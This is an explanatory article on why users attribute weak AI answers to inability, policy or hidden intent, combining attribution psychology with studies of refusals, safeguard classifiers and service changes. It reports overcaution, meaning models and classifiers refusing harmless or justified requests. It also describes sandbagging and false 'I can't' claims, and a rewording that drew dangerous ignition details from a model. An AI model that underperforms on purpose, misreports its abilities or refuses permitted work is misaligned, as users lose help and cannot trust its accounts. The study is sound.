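# How users explain weak AI answers: inability, policy or hidden intent

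## What can lie behind a weak answer

People who use chatbots, coding assistants and other AI systems regularly get weak answers, meaning refusals, partial answers or poor attempts that help less than they expected. The system often gives no sign of the cause, so users supply their own explanation. These explanations fall into three broad groups: the system could not do the task (inability), a rule stopped it (policy), or the company or the model itself had an undisclosed purpose in answering badly (hidden intent). Psychologists call the cause a person assigns to an event an attribution. A misattribution is an attribution to the wrong cause.

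Suppose a programmer runs a small travel site and trains her own model to rank search results. The error should keep falling during training, but it has stopped. She pastes her code into an AI coding assistant and asks why. The reply is fluent and well organized. It recommends a lower learning rate, more data and a longer run, but misses that her script shuffles the training examples without shuffling their labels. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, described much the same position from his own work on a travel app. After bad advice on an AI component, he wrote, he could not know whether the model was confused, the problem had no solution, or some invisible restriction had come into play.

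### Seven candidate causes

The simplest explanation for a weak answer is a capability limit, which means the system could not have done better with the input and computing effort it had. The model may, for example, lack the skill to trace a fault through several files. Because the definition includes input, it also covers many misread requests. If a programmer pastes the training loop but leaves out the data-loading script that contains the fault, no reader could find it. A model can also take a complete request too literally or too freely. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, gives the example of a user who wants better flow in an essay and would not welcome changes to its content.

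A trained refusal habit has a different origin. A refusal is a response that declines the task, and developers teach models to give one. In the basic method they fine-tune the model, which means that they continue its training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Some of these pair harmful requests with refusals, and others pair harmless requests with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training tries to reduce as a weighted sum:

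total error = α × (error on the refusals) + (1 − α) × (error on the helpful answers)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. A larger α makes the model harder to trick into doing harm, but it can also make the model less reliable on ordinary work. Training a model to refuse harmful requests also teaches it to associate refusal with harmless cues in those requests, which Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers. One of their examples is a request for help with a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Only the fraud is objectionable, but training also ties the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video" to refusal. The programmer's site might hold abusive reviews that her model has to rank lower. If she pastes a few of them into her question, it starts to resemble harmful ones, and the assistant may answer only in general terms.

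OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has moved its training away from flat refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which each practice answer gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, r = h × s. Full instructions for something dangerous might earn h = 0.9 and s = 0, for a reward of 0, while a safe overview with h = 0.5 and s = 1 earns 0.5. This training favours partial compliance, meaning general or safe information without the restricted part. The helpfulness score also credits a clear explanation of why the model declined, so such an answer need not be vague about its limits. Without that explanation, partial compliance can look a lot like a shallow grasp of the subject.

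A safeguard classifier can also turn a request away. This is a separate program that flags requests or outputs in restricted areas and triggers a block or another response. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs) and work that could speed up frontier AI development. Anthropic's example of that last area is pipelines for pretraining, the first large stage of a language model's training, and a question about a training pipeline for a travel site is close to that example. In the Claude apps, a flagged request goes to a less capable model and the user sees a notice naming the model that answered, which is called a visible fallback. Firms that use Fable 5 through its programming interface get a block by default, with a code for the reason.

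Classifiers sometimes flag harmless requests. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for software developers, warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the category meant for competing AI models. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 after a suspension, it acknowledged that a new classifier would flag harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that one revision cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's tests, so most of the earlier fallbacks were on requests that Anthropic later allowed.

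The service around a model can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a spell of complaints about the company's coding assistant in spring 2026 to three such changes:

- On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before it answers, from high to medium. The aim was to cut long waits.
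- On March 26 it shipped a bug. Once a session had sat idle for an hour, the software discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn, and the assistant became forgetful and repetitive.
- On April 16 it added an instruction that capped final responses at 100 words unless the task needed more. One evaluation later showed a 3 percent drop.

Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by April 20. The same model might have given a programmer a worse answer about her training run in late March than it would have in February.

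The two remaining causes both involve concealment. In covert weakening, the developer deliberately lowers the quality of an answer without telling the user, as Anthropic briefly did for some requests to Fable 5. Alternatively, the model may choose to underperform. The common name for both is sandbagging.

| Cause | Could the system have done better? | Did anyone intend the weakness? | Whose decision? | Explanation that fits |
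|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | No | No | Nobody's | Inability |
| Misread request | Often only with clearer input | No | Nobody's | Inability |
| Trained refusal habit | Yes | The rule, yes; its spread to harmless requests, no | Developer | Policy |
| Safeguard classifier | Yes | Yes, apart from false alarms | Developer | Policy |
| Change in the service | Only with more effort or a repair | At most as an accepted cost | Developer or operator | Inability, with a company's decision behind it |
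| Covert weakening | Yes | Yes | Developer | Hidden intent |
| Underperformance chosen by the model | Yes | Yes, by the model | Model | Hidden intent |

Some rows fit their label badly. Covert weakening also meets the definition of a policy limit, since the system could have done better but a rule set by its developer, an operator or a government prevented it. Unlike an announced block, it is hidden from the user. Two people who say "policy" and "hidden intent" may therefore have the same mechanism in mind and disagree only about disclosure. Lower effort also fits badly, because the model could do no better with the effort it had, which is a capability limit, but the company chose that effort. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), a taxonomy of refusals, makes the basic distinction between "cannot" (the model has no means of making an image, say) and "should not" (the request might enable stalking).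 This distinction works well for refusals but does not cover a fluent answer that is merely bad.

### Whether anyone meant it, and who decided

A user who complains that "they made it worse" is claiming both that somebody meant the answer to be weak and that a particular party decided it. Either claim can be true without the other. Anthropic chose medium effort to make waits much shorter. It knew that its tests showed slightly lower intelligence, and accepted weaker answers without wanting them. Nobody decided to introduce the bug. The programmer would have seen a less capable assistant in both cases.

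Responsibility for a weak answer can also lie with an operator, a business that builds a product on the developer's model. Anthropic's constitution lets operators restrict what Claude does without giving reasons. It gives the example of an airline that tells its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather, plausibly to avoid seeming to predict delays. A traveller who asks about a storm may not know about this restriction, because users often cannot see the operator's instructions. OpenAI describes a similar chain of command for its models, which consists of its own rules, then instructions from developers and users. It uses "developers" for the businesses that Anthropic calls operators.

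A government's decision can also lie behind a weak answer. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the system card, access to both models stopped on June 12, 2026 after a US export-control directive. Someone whose coding tool switched to an older model that day would have received weaker answers because of the directive.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also show that a policy can hold a model's answers far below what the model is capable of. They share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to vetted partners. In tests of skills such as writing software exploits, Mythos 5 scores far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because its classifiers route those tasks to Opus 4.8. Anyone who judged Fable 5 by those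 answers would badly underrate the underlying model.

The right diagnosis matters for trust calibration, which means relying on a system as much as it deserves for a given task. If the assistant lacks the skill to find faults in training code, the programmer should check its work on similar problems. If a classifier sent her question to another model, she can infer little from the poor answer about how well the assistant will help with her database. If the effort setting was low, she can raise it. If the developer secretly weakens answers, she has less reason to trust a polished reply on any related subject.

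### Why the text rarely settles the cause

The reply the programmer received does not show whether the model missed the shuffled labels or held back. Even an outright refusal may not show what caused it. Anthropic's guide to fallback billing distinguishes blocks by a classifier from refusals by the model itself, but the software that sent the request receives the same stop reason, "refusal", for both. A further field names the classifier's category, but it can be empty. The model's own wording can also mislead, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then help, or do the reverse. For this reason, *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies responses by what they deliver.

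Users never see some of the evidence that could explain a weak answer. After a request made through the API falls back to a substitute model, Anthropic's servers can send later requests in that conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour. A weak answer may therefore result from a question that a classifier flagged, say, half an hour earlier. The later responses still name the model that wrote them, but they no longer include the marker that shows a handoff, and whether the user sees the model's name depends on the product.

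Even developers can struggle to find out why their AI gives weak answers. Anthropic began looking into the complaints about its coding assistant in early March, and at first could not easily distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Neither staff use nor its tests reproduced the problems. Even with the code and the records, the company needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the reasoning bug.

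Users can test a guess about why an answer was weak by asking again or rewording the request. Asking again can help because language models pick their words partly at random and may succeed on a second try. Yuan and colleagues tested rewording and show OpenAI's model o3 giving full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic material at a distance when the question reads like an engineering exercise, but refusing the same details when it opens with a blunt "tell me how". The refusal therefore did not come from ignorance. If rewording works, the model had the ability, but the user still can't tell whether the first wording confused it or triggered a refusal. If rewording fails, the user learns less, because a model that lacks the ability or follows a firm rule would fail either way.

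Pressing the thumbs-down button does not settle why the answer was weak either, although it may affect later models. Developers collect ratings and comparisons from users or paid workers, and they commonly use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers. In the standard formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), where r is the score. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88 percent. Developers then train the assistant to write answers that score highly. The programmer's rating tells them that the answer disappointed her, but usually not why.

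After a user reads a weak answer, her odds that it was covertly weakened rather than an honest mistake equal her prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the answer is under covert weakening than under a mistake. A developer who wants to hide the weakening will try to make the answer look like an ordinary mistake, which keeps the multiplier close to 1. If she started at 1 to 100, she stays near 1 to 100, and a suspicious colleague who started at even odds stays near even odds. A single weak answer therefore usually changes little about what either of them believes, though the subject of the question or a run of failures confined to one restricted area can shift the odds somewhat.

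## How people infer the cause of a failure

Two users can explain the same weak answer differently because they hold different beliefs about what usually causes failures. The psychologist Fritz Heider, who founded the study of such beliefs, wrote in 1958 that people trace the result of an action to "factors within the person and factors within the environment". Someone may succeed in rowing across a lake because they are strong or because the lake is narrow. Similarly, an AI assistant may miss the fault in a programmer's training code because it lacks the skill or because the programmer left out the file that contains the fault.

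A developer's rule is harder to place, because it can sit inside the model as a trained habit or outside it as a classifier.

Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007), in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, report a meta-analysis of 173 studies on whether people blame the situation for their own acts and character for everyone else's. The average difference was close to zero, contrary to what psychologists had long believed, but the pattern did appear for negative events. A weak answer is a negative event, so users may lean towards blaming the assistant rather than their own question, although the studies were about people, not software.

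### Kelley's rule, applied to a chatbot

Kelley (1973), in *The processes of causal attribution*, described how people choose among possible causes when they have seen more than one case. They pick the cause that is present when the effect occurs and absent when it does not, which psychologists call covariation. To do this they use three kinds of information:

- **Consensus:** whether others react to the same thing in the same way.
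- **Distinctiveness:** whether this person reacts that way only to this thing.
- **Consistency:** whether this person reacts that way to it every time.

Suppose a diner sends back the soup. The soup is probably bad if other diners return it too, he rarely complains about food, and he has returned this soup on every visit. He is probably fussy if nobody else returns it and he complains about every dish in every restaurant. If he has never sent it back before, something about that evening may explain it.

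McArthur (1972) tested the rule in *The How and What of Why* with a questionnaire about 16 reactions by other people: emotions, accomplishments, opinions and actions. Some participants also learned whether consensus, distinctiveness and consistency were high or low, while a control group did not. Everyone then named a cause for each reaction.

The programmer can run the same three checks on her assistant:

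1. She gives the same code and question to another company's model. If that model also misses the fault, the question may be hard or incomplete. If it finds the fault, she supplied enough material, and the trouble lies with her assistant or with that occasion.
2. She gives her assistant equally hard faults in other code, such as the booking database of her travel site. If it misses those too, it is probably weak at debugging in general. If it fails only on model training, it may have a gap in its skills, but a rule or covert weakening could also be at work.
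3. She asks the original question several times in fresh conversations. Repeated failure suggests a lasting cause. An occasional success shows that the assistant can find the fault, at least with some luck or more computing effort.

| Does another model fail too? | Does this one fail only on this subject? | Does it fail every time? | What the answers point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Inability, because the question is hard or incomplete; a rule that several companies share would look the same |
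| No | No | Yes | Inability, because this model is weak in general |
| No | Yes | Yes | Policy, hidden intent or a narrow gap in ability |
| Either | Either | No | Chance, low effort or a temporary fault, so usually inability |

The pattern in the third row is the one that makes users suspicious. An announced restriction, a secret one and a gap in the training data can all make one model fail on one subject every time. Kelley's rule helps to locate a cause but does not show whether anyone intended the result. To tell policy from hidden intent, the programmer needs other evidence, such as a notice, a published list of restricted subjects or a record of which model replied.

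Each of the three checks can also mislead. Consistency, for example, is hard to judge because the assistant chooses its words partly at random. If it finds the fault in 40 percent of attempts, about 22 percent of users who try three times (0.6³) would see only failures and conclude that it always fails. Six tries would cut that risk to about 5 percent, but few people ask the same question six times.

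Kelley's rule also assumes that the diner is the same man on every visit. A chatbot can keep its name while the system behind it changes, as happened with Anthropic's coding assistant in spring 2026, so repeated tries may not test the same system.

The distinctiveness check can mislead when a system falls back to another model. If a classifier flags the programmer's first question, the substitute model may also answer her later question about her database in the same conversation. A failure caused by a rule about one subject would then look like a general lack of skill. The consensus check can also mislead, because competing companies restrict some of the same subjects and two refusals may reflect two similar rules.

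Most users can't make these checks because they have only one answer and nothing to compare it with. Kelley's paper has a second account for such cases, in which people rely on what they already believe about causes and discount any one cause when another plausible one is present. Orvis, Cunningham and Kelley (1975), in *A closer examination of causal inference*, proposed that people expect consensus, distinctiveness and consistency to occur in certain combinations. A user who knows only that the assistant failed on a sensitive subject might therefore assume the rest of the suspicious pattern.

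### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, which lies behind the earlier comparison of odds, also shows how far one answer should move a user who weighs several explanations. The probability of each explanation after the answer is

P(cause | answer) = P(cause) × P(answer | cause) ÷ total

where the total is the sum of the products P(cause) × P(answer | cause) over all the explanations.

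Suppose the programmer asks about a sensitive subject and gets a vague answer. She considers three possibilities for that subject: only the assistant's ability limits its answers, an open rule limits them, or the developer covertly weakens them. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of a vague answer | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
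| Inability | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.140 | 0.68 |
| Policy | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.12 |
| Covert weakening | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.205 | 1.00 |

A vague answer is least likely under an open rule, which would more often produce a refusal or a notice. It is most likely under covert weakening, assuming the developer weakens answers by making them vague. The probability of covert weakening therefore rises from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 5. This gives the programmer some reason to be more suspicious, but inability is still more than three times as likely.

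If she could credibly rule out covert weakening, she would divide the probability between inability and policy in proportion to their products. Inability would rise to 0.140 ÷ 0.165, or about 0.85, and policy to about 0.15. A bare denial from the developer would not rule out covert weakening. If a company that secretly weakened its answers would be just as likely to deny it as an honest one, her probability of covert weakening would stay at 0.20.

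The result depends heavily on the inputs. A colleague who starts with probabilities of 0.50 for inability, 0.20 for policy and 0.30 for covert weakening would reach about 0.67 for covert weakening after the same vague answer. If the weakening were disguised well enough to lower the 0.8 to 0.2, the programmer would reach only about 0.06 for covert weakening.

Repeated answers are easy to overcount. If she treated a second vague answer as independent evidence and used the same figures again, her probability for covert weakening would reach 0.51. But a model that lacks some information will probably still lack it the next time she asks. If every explanation makes a second vague answer 90 percent likely once the first has appeared, the second answer should not change her probabilities.

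### Stability, control and blame

People also use the cause they settle on to predict what will happen next and to decide whom to blame. In *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, Weiner (1985) sorts causes by locus (whether the cause lies inside or outside the person who acts), stability (whether it lasts) and controllability (whether someone could have changed it at will).

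In ten studies that Weiner reviewed, people explained success and failure mainly by ability and effort. One of his examples is a newspaper report about a football coach whose team had lost nine of its last ten games. The coach had ruled out bad luck and was considering whether his players lacked ability or were not really trying. People who suspect an AI model of sandbagging are choosing between much the same two explanations.

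In an early version of the theory, Weiner and his colleagues classified four common causes by locus and stability. All four have a counterpart in a chatbot:

| Cause | Locus | Stability | Counterpart in a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Internal | Stable | The model's skill |
| Effort | Internal | Unstable | How long the model works on a problem |
| Task difficulty | External | Stable | How hard the question is |
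| Luck | External | Unstable | The random choice of words |

Weiner later conceded that the labels "stable" for ability and "unstable" for effort do not always fit, since people can improve their ability and often see laziness as a lasting trait. The labels fit chatbots loosely too, because an update can change a model's skill overnight, while a company may leave the effort setting alone for months.

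Stability mainly affects expectations. People who blame a failure on a lasting cause expect more failures than those who blame a passing one. Weiner cites research on faulty products in which customers who blamed a bad company wanted their money back, and those who blamed a bad shipment preferred an exchange. By the same logic, a user who blames a passing glitch will try the assistant again, and one who blames missing ability may stop using it for that task.

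How much people blame someone for a failure depends partly on whether that person could have controlled it. In a survey Weiner describes, more than 85 percent of the episodes that made people angry involved either a voluntary act they thought unjustified or an avoidable accident. People tend to feel pity instead when nobody could have controlled the failure. Weiner warns that these links are common but do not always hold.

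How controllable the cause of a chatbot's failure seems depends on whether the user is thinking of the model or the company. The model cannot switch off a classifier that screens its requests, but the company can. Two users may therefore agree that a classifier blocked a request, but only the one thinking of the company will see a cause that someone could have changed.

Control also differs from intent. Ratings of the two correlate at about 0.90, but Weiner points out that a driver who did not mean to kill a pedestrian still should have controlled the speed. Similarly, Anthropic could perhaps have prevented the bug that made its coding assistant forgetful, but did not want it. Users can reasonably be angry about such a bug without suspecting a hidden purpose.

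People use these distinctions when they refuse each other. Fang and Zhao (2026), in *A closer look at explanations in refusals*, asked 100 Chinese university students to write refusals for various social situations. Most of the reasons they gave were causes beyond their control, which reduce blame and protect the relationship. Weiner cites research in which people who turned down a date claimed to be ill rather than give the hurtful reason. Listeners have therefore learned that "I can't" sometimes means "I don't want to", and some may hear a chatbot's "I can't" the same way.

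### Causes and reasons

Weiner's properties describe causes, but people explain intentional behavior differently from unintentional behavior. Malle and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences: "Anne studied for the test all night because she wanted to do well" and "Anne was nervous about the test results because she wanted to do well." In the first, wanting to do well is Anne's reason, since she considered it and chose to study because of it. In the second, it causes her nervousness, which she did not choose.

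People can explain an intentional act by the person's reasons, which are the beliefs and desires the person was aware of when deciding. They can also explain it by background, such as upbringing or culture, which Malle and colleagues call the causal history of the reasons. If Kim did not vote, someone could give her reason, "she thought that none of the candidates was trustworthy", or give background, "she is lazy". Laziness is background because Kim did not think to herself that she was lazy and should therefore stay at home.

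The programmer could explain her weak answer in any of these ways:

- "It missed the fault because the file was too long" names a cause and implies no intention.
- "It held back because it thought I was building a rival model" gives a reason and treats the model as an agent with a purpose.
- "It held back because the company trained it to be careful" also treats the answer as deliberate but explains it by the model's background.

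Malle and colleagues found that a reason stops making sense if the person was not aware of it. For example, it makes little sense to say that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had painted her room if she did not know that he had. The same test applies to policy limits, where a rule can count as a model's reason for declining if the model considered it. But if a separate classifier blocks the request before the model replies, the model has no reason of its own, and a user who says "it refused because it thought I was dangerous" misattributes the refusal.

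Users who suspect a model of sandbagging must also believe it has the skill to do better. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, summarize earlier research finding that people judge whether an act is intentional by looking for a desire for the outcome, a belief that the act will bring it about, an intention to act, the skill to do it and awareness of doing it. To hide a bug deliberately, a model must first be able to find it. Someone who thinks the assistant is hopeless at debugging therefore has little reason to accuse it of holding back, though the company might still have weakened it.

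### When people credit machines with intentions

Thellman and colleagues also tested whether people judge machines by these standards. They showed 90 Swedish-speaking university students pictures and short descriptions of eight events in a kitchen, including mopping the floor, burning a cake, breaking a glass and lying about having cooked dinner. The cook, Ellis, was a person for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. Students rated how intentional, controllable and desirable each event was, and how plausible they found seven types of explanation. The ratings for the person and the robot were broadly similar, differing mainly in how plausible students found goals and lasting traits as explanations.

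The psychologists Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle used a larger range of behaviours. According to *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), each participant judged how desirable, intentional and surprising the behaviours were, with either a human or a robot as the actor. Participants judged some behaviours similarly for both actors and others differently. De Graaf and Malle later studied how people explain a robot's behaviour. *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, by Thellman and de Graaf, cites that work as evidence that people spontaneously use the same kinds of explanation for robots as for humans.

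Some people go further and credit a robot with thoughts about what people are thinking. In an online experiment by Thellman and de Graaf, 155 participants watched a video in which a man or woman tried to trick a robot by moving a ball while the robot looked away. Only about 19 percent explained that the robot did what it did next because it believed the human was deceiving it. These participants were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later negotiation.

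People also seem to find it natural to explain a machine's behavior in terms of purpose, even when the machine looks nothing like a person. *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025) reports two surveys. In one, 54 people explained what vehicles did in 14 traffic scenarios. In the other, 356 people rated explanations for complexity, quality and trustworthiness, and they judged explanations by purpose significantly better in quality than explanations of what would have happened otherwise.

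Attributing a purpose to a machine, however, is a weaker claim than saying it made a deliberate choice. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) examined what explanations people expect from a robot. Most of the human-like explanations cited what the robot perceived, wanted or thought, and very few cited a choice or a feeling. Only two explanations mentioned what the robot could have done instead. Users who accuse a model of sandbagging assume such an alternative, since they believe it could have answered well and chose not to.

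People can also talk about what a machine wants without believing it wants anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, rather than from its physical state or its design. Thellman and colleagues note that complex robots are often too hard to predict from their design, which leaves the intentional stance as the practical choice. They compare it to watching a cartoon, where viewers understand that Donald Duck is angry without thinking he exists. A user who complains that "it doesn't want to help me" may likewise be speaking figuratively.

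Research suggests that fluent text encourages people to attribute a mind to language models. *LLMorphism* (2026) argues that people tend to assume a mind behind open-ended, meaningful language because, for most of history, such language came overwhelmingly from humans. It cites studies from 2024 to 2026 in which users attributed mental states to language models, including capacities for experience. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that people credit a model with different mental capacities when it is introduced as a companion. But people who believe a model can think or feel do not necessarily believe that it gave a bad answer on purpose.

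Consumer research shows that people can also see less intention in a machine than in a person. *Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2022) compared consumers' responses to offers from an AI agent and from a human. When an offer was worse than expected, people were more satisfied and more likely to buy if it came from the AI, but they responded more positively to the human when the offer was better than expected. Garvey and colleagues attribute both results to people seeing less selfish intent in an AI's bad offer and less kind intent in its good one.

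These findings apply only partly to chatbots. People probably do explain a chatbot's behaviour by beliefs and desires, since they do so with robots, cars and language models. The ratings are a weaker guide because participants in the kitchen study knew what Ellis had done, and a description such as "lies about having cooked the dinner" already includes the intention. A chatbot user has to guess whether anything deliberate happened. The kitchen study also asked about Ellis, not about the firm that built the robot. A chatbot user may see no selfish motive in the model, as Garvey and colleagues would predict, and still suspect one in the company that sells it.

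## The reasons models give for not helping

A system that declines a request often gives a reason, and this stated reason may be the most direct evidence the user has about the cause. It may be false, because a language model writes it like any other text, with no guarantee that it matches the actual cause. If the assistant tells the programmer that it cannot inspect her training script, her conclusion should depend on how often models say this when they lack the ability and how often they say it when a rule forbids it.

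### "Cannot" and "should not"

In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum and colleagues sorted refusals into 16 categories under those two headings. "Cannot" covers a missing channel (such as image output), a missing skill, missing information and requests that make no sense. "Should not" covers an operator's instructions, the law, dangerous information, copyright, privacy and explicit content.

A model may be unable to help and also have a policy against helping. If someone asks a text-only model for a sexually explicit picture, the model cannot draw it and has a rule against doing so. Either reason would be true, but a user told only that the model cannot draw might waste time looking for one that can.

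The wording of a refusal often doesn't show whether the model cannot help or should not. To illustrate their categories, von Recum and colleagues use the sample refusal "Sorry, I can't help with that" for requests involving a book that the operator has told the model not to reproduce, a dangerous virus and a song lyric. All three are "should not" cases, but in ordinary English "can't" can refer to either ability or permission.

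Even people who could study the request and the reply together often disagreed about the reason for a refusal. When four annotators independently labelled 501 refusals, they all agreed on a single category in 27 percent of cases, and in about 10 percent they chose four or more different categories between them. Von Recum and colleagues attribute this partly to refusals that were one short sentence with no explanation. The researchers had also deliberately picked unusual refusals, and 16 categories allow more disagreement than a choice between inability and policy, so users may do somewhat better than these figures suggest.

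### Four kinds of stated reason

Many refusals in that collection appealed to ethics, but von Recum and colleagues left ethics out of their categories because it overlapped too much with the others. Li and colleagues put it back in. They wanted to sort refusals by the explanation a user reads, and they drew on research about the excuses people give when they say no, which also tell the listener who is responsible.

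| Stated reason | Typical wording | Who seems responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | "I can't help with that." | Nobody in particular |
| Capacity-based | "I do not have sufficient information to answer this question." | The model, which lacks the means |
| Policy-based | "My guidelines won't allow me to discuss that." | Whoever set the rules |
| Ethics-based | "Promoting violence is unsafe and unethical." | The user, for asking |

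Li and colleagues count "I cannot fulfill this request" as bare because it gives no reason. They also ignore "As an AI" unless something more specific follows. When a refusal contains several reasons, they label it by the one nearest to the refusing phrase, so a reply that mentions both harm and company guidelines counts only once.

The researchers sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and collected 3,200 prompt-response pairs. Four of the 16 were other models on the list with extended reasoning switched on. The prompts came from a safety benchmark and logs of real conversations, and covered 14 kinds of harm, from violent crime to defamation. Two researchers labelled 100 pairs by hand, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then labelled the whole set. GPT-5.5's label for the stated reason matched the human label in 72 of 77 refusals.

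The models refused in their own words 2,461 times. About 70 percent of these refusals gave an ethical reason, 23 percent were bare, 6 percent cited policy and 1 percent cited a lack of capacity. The mix varied a good deal between models:

| Model | Refusals | Bare | Capacity | Policy | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 157 | 92% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 176 | 23% | 1% | 3% | 73% |
| GPT-5.3 | 175 | 9% | 1% | 3% | 87% |
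| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 169 | 1% | 4% | 6% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 171 | 4% | 1% | 4% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 110 | 5% | 0% | 21% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 154 | 68% | 1% | 12% | 18% |

OpenAI's earlier models gave almost no explanation for their refusals, while its later models gave mostly moral reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited rules more often than any other model tested, but in only about a fifth of its refusals.

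These percentages are weak evidence about refusals in everyday use, because every prompt was harmful. Such prompts make ethical reasons more likely and leave few occasions for a refusal to be based on inability. A harmless question that resembles a forbidden one might get a different mix of reasons. Li and colleagues also studied only the text of the refusals and did not ask users how they interpreted it, although they cite earlier research in which people found brief denials more frustrating than informative ones.

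The figures do help with the programmer's problem, however. Since the prompts were harmful, rules or trained habits presumably caused nearly all of the 2,461 refusals. Only 19 (0.8 percent) cited a lack of capacity, and some of those claims may have been true. If a model that really lacks an ability says so in 40 percent of its refusals (an invented figure), it is 0.40 ÷ 0.008 = 50 times as likely to claim inability when it lacks the ability as when it is following a rule. A user who started at odds of 1 to 4 for inability would move to 50 to 4, or 12.5 to 1, after reading such a claim.

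A bare "I can't help with that" would barely change her estimate if both causes produce it about equally often. The calculation also fails on any subject where a model has learned in training to claim inability. If the model did so in 40 percent of its refusals there, the ratio would fall to 1 and the claim would not be evidence for either cause.

### "I can't" from a model that can

*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) draws on one 86-turn conversation in Korean between Lee and a commercial model that the paper calls Model-Z. Early on, the model analysed the Korean market for AI recruitment start-ups in detail and without hesitation. When Lee asked about the company that made the model, it repeatedly replied that it could not judge without internal documents, which it had not needed to judge other companies.

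Lee called the pattern "learned incapacity", after learned helplessness, in which people or animals stop trying because nothing they did before made a difference. When Lee pointed out the double standard, the model agreed that an outsider would see an obvious inconsistency, but it still denied that any rule forbade the judgement and said it had no basis for making one.

The contrast between the two subjects is suggestive, but the tasks were not equally hard. Forecasting a start-up's chances takes public knowledge of a market. One of Lee's questions about the provider was whether it had trained the model to push customers towards a paid service, which outsiders may really be unable to determine. The model's concessions are also weak evidence, because Lee deliberately pressed it to explain its contradictions, and a model may agree with a persistent user even when the user is wrong.

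The paper gives the tendency to refuse as 1 / (1 + e^(−β(A − C))), where A is the pressure from rules and training, C is the model's competence and β sets how sharply refusal responds to the gap between them. The formula does not strengthen the case, because Lee estimated the gap from the same labelled turns that it is meant to explain. Lee presents the study as a demonstration of a method and names other possible causes, including keyword filters, a real lack of information and caution about legal liability. The study covers one user's conversation with one unnamed model, so it cannot show how common false claims of inability are.

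A better test measures the ability separately. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) did this with political requests to Chinese-developed models. These models refused to help with collective action far more often than they refused to express a political position, even when the action was lawful, peaceful and supportive of the government. But they also refused 42 percent of anti-government requests that had little to do with mobilisation. To check whether the models could tell criticism from mobilisation, the researchers asked them, in Chinese, to classify the requests instead of answering them, and concluded that inability to distinguish the two did not explain the refusals.

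The programmer's check on other code can serve the same purpose. If her assistant says it cannot analyse data-loading code but finds the same fault in an unrelated script, its general claim was false.

A model's claim that it lacks information is harder to test than a claim about its skill. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of how models handle questions about political figures, found that some replies counted as refusals only because they stated that the model had no information about the person. Such statements may be true, since no model has information about everyone. But models often make up facts about people they have little information on, so unusual caution about particular politicians could also be a trained behavior.

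### Company rules in moral language

An ethical reason can also hide a policy, because the refusals developers use as training examples often include a justification. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that most refusals in a sample of 256 items from one safety-training dataset opened by declining and then gave a rationale. A model trained on such data learns the refusal and the reason together, so a moral argument in its answer does not show that it weighed the argument before declining.

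One way to test whether the moral reason matters is to remove it and see whether the model still refuses. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) came close to this in *Blind Refusal*. With a model's help, they wrote 1,290 requests as if from people who wanted to get round a rule set by a landlord, a school, an employer, a government or some other authority. The rule was fair in a control group, and in the rest it was plainly indefensible or unfairly applied, or the user had a compelling reason to break it. One such user was a journalist facing censorship under an authoritarian government.

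Across 18 model configurations, models helped in 4.2 percent of the control cases, where the rule was justified, and in 24.6 percent of the others. The merits of the rule made some difference, but about three-quarters of the people with a good case still got no usable help.

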